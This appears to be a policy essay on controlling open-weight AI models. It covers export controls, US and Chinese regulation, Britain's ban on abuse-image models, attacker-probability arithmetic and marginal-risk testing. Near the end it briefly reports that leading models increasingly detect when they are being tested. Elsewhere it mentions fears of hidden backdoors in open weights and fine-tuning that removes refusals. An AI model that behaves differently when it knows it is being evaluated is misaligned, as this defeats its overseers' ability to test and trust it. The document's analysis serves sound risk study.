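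As of early December, the US government does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot or placed it on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. It had also held back before K3 appeared. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration had delayed to avoid friction with Beijing.

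Zhipu's experience suggests that listing Moonshot would not have kept Moonshot's models off the internet. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2. In September 2026 it released a newer model that the US standards agency NIST called the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. An American developer found that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The list mainly restricts exports to Zhipu, such as chips, so it may have slowed the company's work, but there is no way to tell by how much.

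### What the House investigation found

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, described Zhipu's September model in a report of 20 November 2026, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. They had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matches them on both price and performance.

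Some companies use Chinese models heavily. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

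Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A rule like SOPA's, which would have ordered payment companies to cut off foreign sites, would therefore have had no payments to block. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison probably exaggerates how hard the models would be to replace. DoorDash's longest reported estimate was six months, for one model built into a larger system, and a company can change software without sending workers to phone masts. The report's better point is that the models are hard to find, because someone can download one, alter it, rename it and build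 it into another product without telling the buyer where it came from.

The report also describes a case of actual harm, in which attackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is more concrete than most evidence about open-weight models, but it does not establish that the attackers would have failed with another model or with none.

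### Limits on what governments buy and use

A government can restrict what its own staff and suppliers use without banning a model for anyone else. Texas barred DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia barred the company's products from federal devices a few days later. Both governments acted mainly because they feared data would go to China, which is a risk of using DeepSeek's app and website but not of running the weights on an agency's own computers.

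Some American politicians want to go further. Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Secretary to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, because open weights might contain hidden backdoors that auditing cannot rule out (Semafor). The House chairmen also recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These are proposals, and the chairmen's report does not change any rule.

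Purchasing rules address the fear of backdoors because they protect the government's own systems even if everyone else keeps using the model, but they don't stop a criminal from downloading and using it. They also work only if contractors know what is in their software. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have used models from Zhipu, and according to an article in Just Security, code written for a startup today may end up with a defence contractor tomorrow. The chairmen therefore group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

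### The reported gap in American review before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the details by October, so outsiders could not tell which models the arrangement covered.

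The US government's AI risk review reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticises this exclusion but opposes any ban on such models. It blames the exclusion on the industry's campaign against restrictions on Chinese models, which it says went too far by implying that open models should also be exempt from risk rules.

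If the exclusion is real, it exempts the models for which review before release matters most. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours when the government raised a problem, so a flaw that a reviewer missed could still be contained. Only a review before publication can keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading. The practical defence of the exclusion is that American developers of open-weight models are trying to catch up with Chinese developers, whom no American review can delay, and a month's wait would put them further behind. That defence would be stronger if the best American open-weight models posed little danger, but establishing that would require testing them.

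### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government is better placed than any other to act before publication, because Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided whether to restrict these models, though many observers had expected it to for years. In a speech the month before, Xi Jinping had encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. By then China's commerce ministry was discussing export controls on weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to the research firm Trivium China.

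On 16 October the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but does not cover letting foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. The American order of June did nearly the reverse by cutting foreigners off from hosted models.

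The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It would therefore not restrict copying of K3's weights or those of any earlier downloadable Chinese model. A new open release of a listed technology would need a licence, obtained through a simplified procedure. The State Department interpreted its own exemption for public material the same way during the Liberator dispute.

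A Chinese licence could be much more effective than the State Department's was. Moonshot and Zhipu are large, identifiable companies that depend on the government's goodwill, and few amateurs could train a model to rival theirs. But the ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and the House report describes open release as a Chinese strategy to gain influence abroad. Beijing may want the power to stop a few models while approving nearly all the rest.

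The controls were still a draft in early December. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. It is too early to say whether any developer has held back a model because of the controls.

### Britain's ban on one kind of model

Britain has banned image models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, including copies that people already have. Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one faces up to five years in prison. The government proposed the offence in its Crime and Policing Bill in 2025. In November of that year it also proposed letting approved developers and child protection groups test whether models can produce such material, which they could not otherwise do without risking prosecution.

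This is the only measure described here that applies to the person who keeps the file. The law depends on what the model was made or adapted for, so it doesn't cover a general image model that someone could misuse but hasn't adapted for misuse. Police also have to find the file, which may be on a private computer that never connects to a hosting site. The offence is too new to judge whether it has reduced the number of such models or the images made with them.

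### Where export controls might still work

Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) observes that export controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims and focusing instead on the companies that provide access to models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

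The events of 2026 suggest that governments can control identifiable companies that still have something to withhold. Chips are physical, and a developer needs a great many of them before it has a model to publish. Just Security's article therefore recommends that Washington close the routes by which Moonshot allegedly obtained chips, and stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. Such controls can delay the next model but would not affect K3. Governments can also control closed weights and hosted access, as Anthropic's shutdown showed, and large hosts that need a contract with the developer.

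The delay from controlling chips may be short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The House chairmen treat Zhipu's September model as proof that a six-month gap no longer holds, but matching Mythos Preview after five months would be within AISI's range. The size of the gap also doesn't show how much export controls contributed to it, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced with all the chips they wanted.

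### Does restriction drive use out of sight?

Gomes expects restrictions on open-weight models to backfire by pushing users towards services and copies that governments can't see. Strong models are already available to everyone, including developers abroad who build on them. He cites DeepSeek-V3, which drew on techniques from American open releases. Its final training run reportedly cost only about $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and equipment.

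The House investigation supports part of this. It found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track, partly because companies download them for free, so spending records reveal little. But the models were entirely legal at the time, so publishing the weights was enough to make their use hard to track, without any restriction.

A ban could still make matters worse, because a company that kept using a banned model would have a strong reason to rename it and say nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees which models they used and what for because they had broken no law.

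## Where model weights differ from gun files and films

Films, gun files and model weights can all be copied perfectly at almost no cost, but they differ in ways that affect how well a control would work. The last column of the table shows whether each difference makes weights easier or harder to control than films and gun files.

| Feature | Films and songs | Gun files | Model weights | Control of weights |
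|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | Studios and artists | Hobbyists | A few companies train the leading models | Easier before publication |
| Size and hardware | Gigabytes at most for a typical copy; any player | Megabytes; a printer | From a few gigabytes and a laptop to terabytes and a data centre | Easier for the largest models |
| Step between file and harm | None | Making the gun and buying ammunition | None for fraud or hacking, laboratory work for a pathogen | Depends on the harm |
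| Lawful use | Wide, with permission | Narrow | Very wide | Harder |
| Alteration | Rarely matters | Easy on screen, but needs physical testing | Cheap, and can make a model more dangerous | Harder |
| Replacement by a newer version | Rare | Over years | Within weeks or months | Mixed |
| Gain to defenders | None | Little | Large in computer security, doubtful in biology | Harder where defenders gain |

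### Who can make the file

Gun designs come from a scattered online community. *Printing Violence*, from the gun-control group Everytown, describes some of the community's members as indifferent to the danger and links the community to extremists who want to undermine gun laws. Whatever their motives, designers are hard to find and easy to replace.

Far fewer people can train a leading AI model than can design a printable gun. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best open-weight models on it come from a handful of companies, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Governments know who these companies are before they publish anything. Nobel and colleagues add that AI depends on chips, data, skilled staff and other components that different parties control. A government can regulate any of these, whereas a gun designer needs little more than an ordinary computer.

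Money and chips may become less of a barrier to training capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5 the year before. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the comparison suggests that a developer willing to follow a few months behind can spend much less. Once a company has published a model, anyone with modest skills can fine-tune it, so having few producers makes control easier mainly before the first release.

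### Size and hardware

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each is 4 gigabytes, slightly less than a DVD holds, and downloads in a little over five minutes at 100 megabits per second. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about 35 hours at the same speed. Home connections often upload more slowly than they download, and at 20 megabits per second, uploading one copy of K3 would take about a week.

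Few people own the data-centre chips that K3 needs, but people can rent them. Hyperstack, a cloud company advertising its own service, ran K3 on 32 Nvidia chips the day after Moonshot published the weights. Its price was $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, which a criminal group could afford. The rental company can check who its customers are and turn some away, which nobody can do when a person prints a gun or watches a pirated film at home.

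Size offers only temporary protection, because smaller models keep improving. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers sometimes tune small models to do well on particular tests.

### From file to harm

The harm a film studio complains about happens as soon as someone copies the film without paying. A gun file does no harm until someone has made the gun and bought ammunition, which a printer can't produce, as EFF points out. Governments can regulate some of these steps, as the United States did with gun kits.

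Model weights resemble films for some harms and gun files for others. A fraudster can send a model's output straight to a victim, and a hacker can use it against a network, without making anything physical. Someone who wants to make a pathogen, like someone printing a gun, needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In a randomised trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory procedures, though they probably helped novices get further through the intermediate steps.

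Studies done entirely at a computer can't measure that practical barrier. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Someone who does well on such tasks may still fail in the laboratory. Because laboratory work is needed, governments can also act at other points, such as through the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen their customers' orders.

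### Lawful use and alteration

Earlier bans on software covered narrow functions, such as strong encryption or unlocking DVDs. Nobel and colleagues note that governments never came close to outlawing open-source software as a whole, but that some AI proposals would have stopped open release of the most advanced models. Their example is California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have given developers duties that nobody could carry out on copies already in other people's hands.

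A broad rule on weights would affect many more lawful users than a rule on gun files. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at diagnosing difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, on an earlier open model called GPT-J. A legislature could ban WormGPT with little effect on lawful users, but banning every model that someone could turn into a similar tool would ban most of the models that hospitals and companies use.

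Small changes to a gun file defeat exact matching, as 3D Printing Industry notes, and the same is true of model weights. But someone improving a gun design has to print the new version and see whether it survives firing, while someone who fine-tunes a model can test the result on the same computer within minutes. A rule based only on how a model behaves at release would miss versions whose refusals people later removed.

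### How quickly models are replaced, and who gains from them

New models can very quickly make a ban on a particular model outdated. CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Eight days later, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which was better at hacking. A list of banned models would need constant updating, whereas a studio can protect the same film for decades.

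Rapid replacement helps regulators in some ways. Lawful users move on to newer models, so fewer have a reason to keep and share the old one. An old model also becomes less useful to hackers as companies fix the flaws it can find. But information about how to make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

Defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws in their own software, while a pirated film does nothing to protect its studio. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of using different models in a simulated attack on a company network. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Cheap models let small organisations test their own defences but also let criminals make many more attempts.

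AISI found that open-weight models trail closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders with early access to closed models therefore have less time to prepare.

### Why deterring most users may leave most of the risk

Most of the measures against piracy worked by deterring casual users. That may do much less to prevent a catastrophe because, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns, when many people have access to a dangerous technology, just one of them could cause devastation.

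Suppose N people independently try to carry out an attack, and each has a 0.01 probability of succeeding. The probability that they all fail is 0.99^N, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N.

| Would-be attackers | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

If harm adds up, as lost film sales do, the middle column matters most, because removing 90 per cent of users removes 90 per cent of the harm. The last column matters more if a single success would be a catastrophe. Cutting 1,000 attackers to 100 still leaves a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, and it takes a second 90 per cent cut to bring that down to 10 per cent. The first cut still has some value because it reduces the expected number of catastrophes from ten to one.

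The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that everyone tries once with the same chance of success, and that the measure doesn't change the chances of those who remain. The assumption of equal chances is the least realistic. If instead 10 of the 1,000 are skilled and succeed with probability 0.2, while the other 990 succeed with probability 0.0001, the chance of at least one success is about 90 per cent. A measure that deters 900 of the unskilled attackers but none of the skilled ones lowers that chance only to 89 per cent.

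AI could change who is most likely to be responsible for an attack by making attacks simpler. *Who Should We Fear More* models an attacker who must complete a series of steps. Powerful attackers are the most likely culprits when there are many steps, but weaker attackers can become more likely as the number of steps falls, because there are so many more of them.

For example, suppose one strong attacker completes each step with probability 0.9, and 100 weak attackers each do so with probability 0.5. If the attack takes ten steps, the strong attacker succeeds with probability 0.35, and the weak ones together average only 0.1 successes. If it takes two steps, the strong attacker's chance rises to 0.81, but the weak ones together average 25 successes. Deterring casual users would therefore prevent few successful attacks if ten steps are needed, but many if only two are.

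### How many attackers are there?

The result also depends on how likely an attack is to begin with. If each of 1,000 attackers has a 0.0001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent. Removing 900 of them at random reduces that to 1 per cent, so in this case a 90 per cent cut in attackers removes nearly 90 per cent of the risk.

The published estimates for biological attacks are closer to this second case. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers attacks by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic.

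Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus and avoid being stopped. If AI could coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack, the number would rise to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise less steeply, from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, because the people who gain the ability are less likely to try than trained laboratory biologists. Righetti assumes that a fifth of attacks would start an epidemic, which works out to roughly one attack every 130 years without AI help and one every 20 years with it.

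If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the chance of at least one epidemic in 30 years would be 26 per cent. Preventing 90 per cent of attacks would reduce that chance to 3 per cent. This is much more hopeful than the result for 1,000 attackers, but the measure would have to stop people who are prepared to make a virus.

All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's estimates of the annual risk with AI help range from 0.15 to 13 per cent. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts considered a broader category, human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

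### Will history repeat itself?

The security engineer Alec Muffett argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that attempts to keep weights secret will fail, as earlier attempts to control digital files did. He lists three he watched closely: the attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, encryption, and copied music and films.

Muffett thinks Unix is the closest parallel. AT&T, which owned it, gave universities the source code under strict legal conditions, which people largely ignored as they copied and hoarded it. By Muffett's account, this went on from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, which anyone could copy and change, became a serious replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out. AI has moved faster. Less than two years after the first leak of a large company's model, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500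 computers. Muffett concluded that companies should compete by giving their work away and staying ahead, and he expected China, Japan and India to benefit if Western countries did not.

Muffett was right about China, whose companies now make most of the best open-weight models. But his main example, Unix, supports his argument less than it seems to. The secrecy around Unix became irrelevant because programmers wrote a free replacement, not because copies leaked, and by his own dates that took 20 years. A delay that long would be extremely valuable if the file could help someone make a pathogen. Muffett is also mainly concerned with whether companies succeed commercially, and a company may do so by publishing a model that makes other people less safe.

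The main reply to him is that volunteers could write Linux on ordinary computers but can't train a leading AI model on them. Anthropic argues that without American chips, China can't build stronger models than the United States because it makes too few advanced chips of its own. Restricting chips would therefore also slow the training of dangerous models in places American law doesn't reach. Anthropic concedes that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American models.

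Concentrated production also helps less if one developer can undo everyone else's caution. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the group least worried about a danger may determine what happens. The formula for attackers applies here too. If each developer had a 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65 per cent with ten developers and 19 per cent with two. Having few developers lowers the risk considerably, but only an agreement that covers all of them could bring it close to zero. Anthropic accepts that safety testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest.

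### What does a new model add?

If a dangerous ability is already widely available, withholding one more file achieves little. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose a six-step test of marginal risk, the risk an open-weight model adds to existing risk.

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models.
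3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers applied the test to two cases. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could scan their own software first, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully.

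Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake intimate images. Such images existed before open-weight image models, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But the models let people without technical skill make realistic images of a particular person on a phone or laptop, and real people had already been harmed. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, but favoured action against versions made specifically for abuse.

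Their finding on software flaws may no longer hold. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on AI not greatly shifting the balance towards attackers. The tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI are more recent evidence of the kind the fourth step requires. K3 added a moderate amount to what people could already download, but more to what they could get from a hosted model with working safeguards.

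Developers can apply the test themselves before they publish a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did so with gpt-oss. OpenAI would not be able to intervene after release, so it gave more weight than usual to the difference between the new model and existing ones, including open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It did not fine-tune those models for harmful tasks, so comparing them with a version of gpt-oss that had been fine-tuned for such tasks would tend to overstate what gpt-oss added.

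The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose a government allows any model that raises the risk by no more than 10 per cent over the models already available. Ten permitted releases that each raised it by the full 10 per cent would multiply the risk by about 2.6. Comparing every new model with the same fixed starting point would reveal the increase, but by then a regulator could restrict only the next model.

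A comparison on release day can also miss the effects of later fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested. They recommend setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new assessment. For an open-weight model, a new assessment could alert defenders, but the developer could not recall copies already downloaded.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits or include the downsides of withholding the model. It also covers only dangers that someone has thought of.
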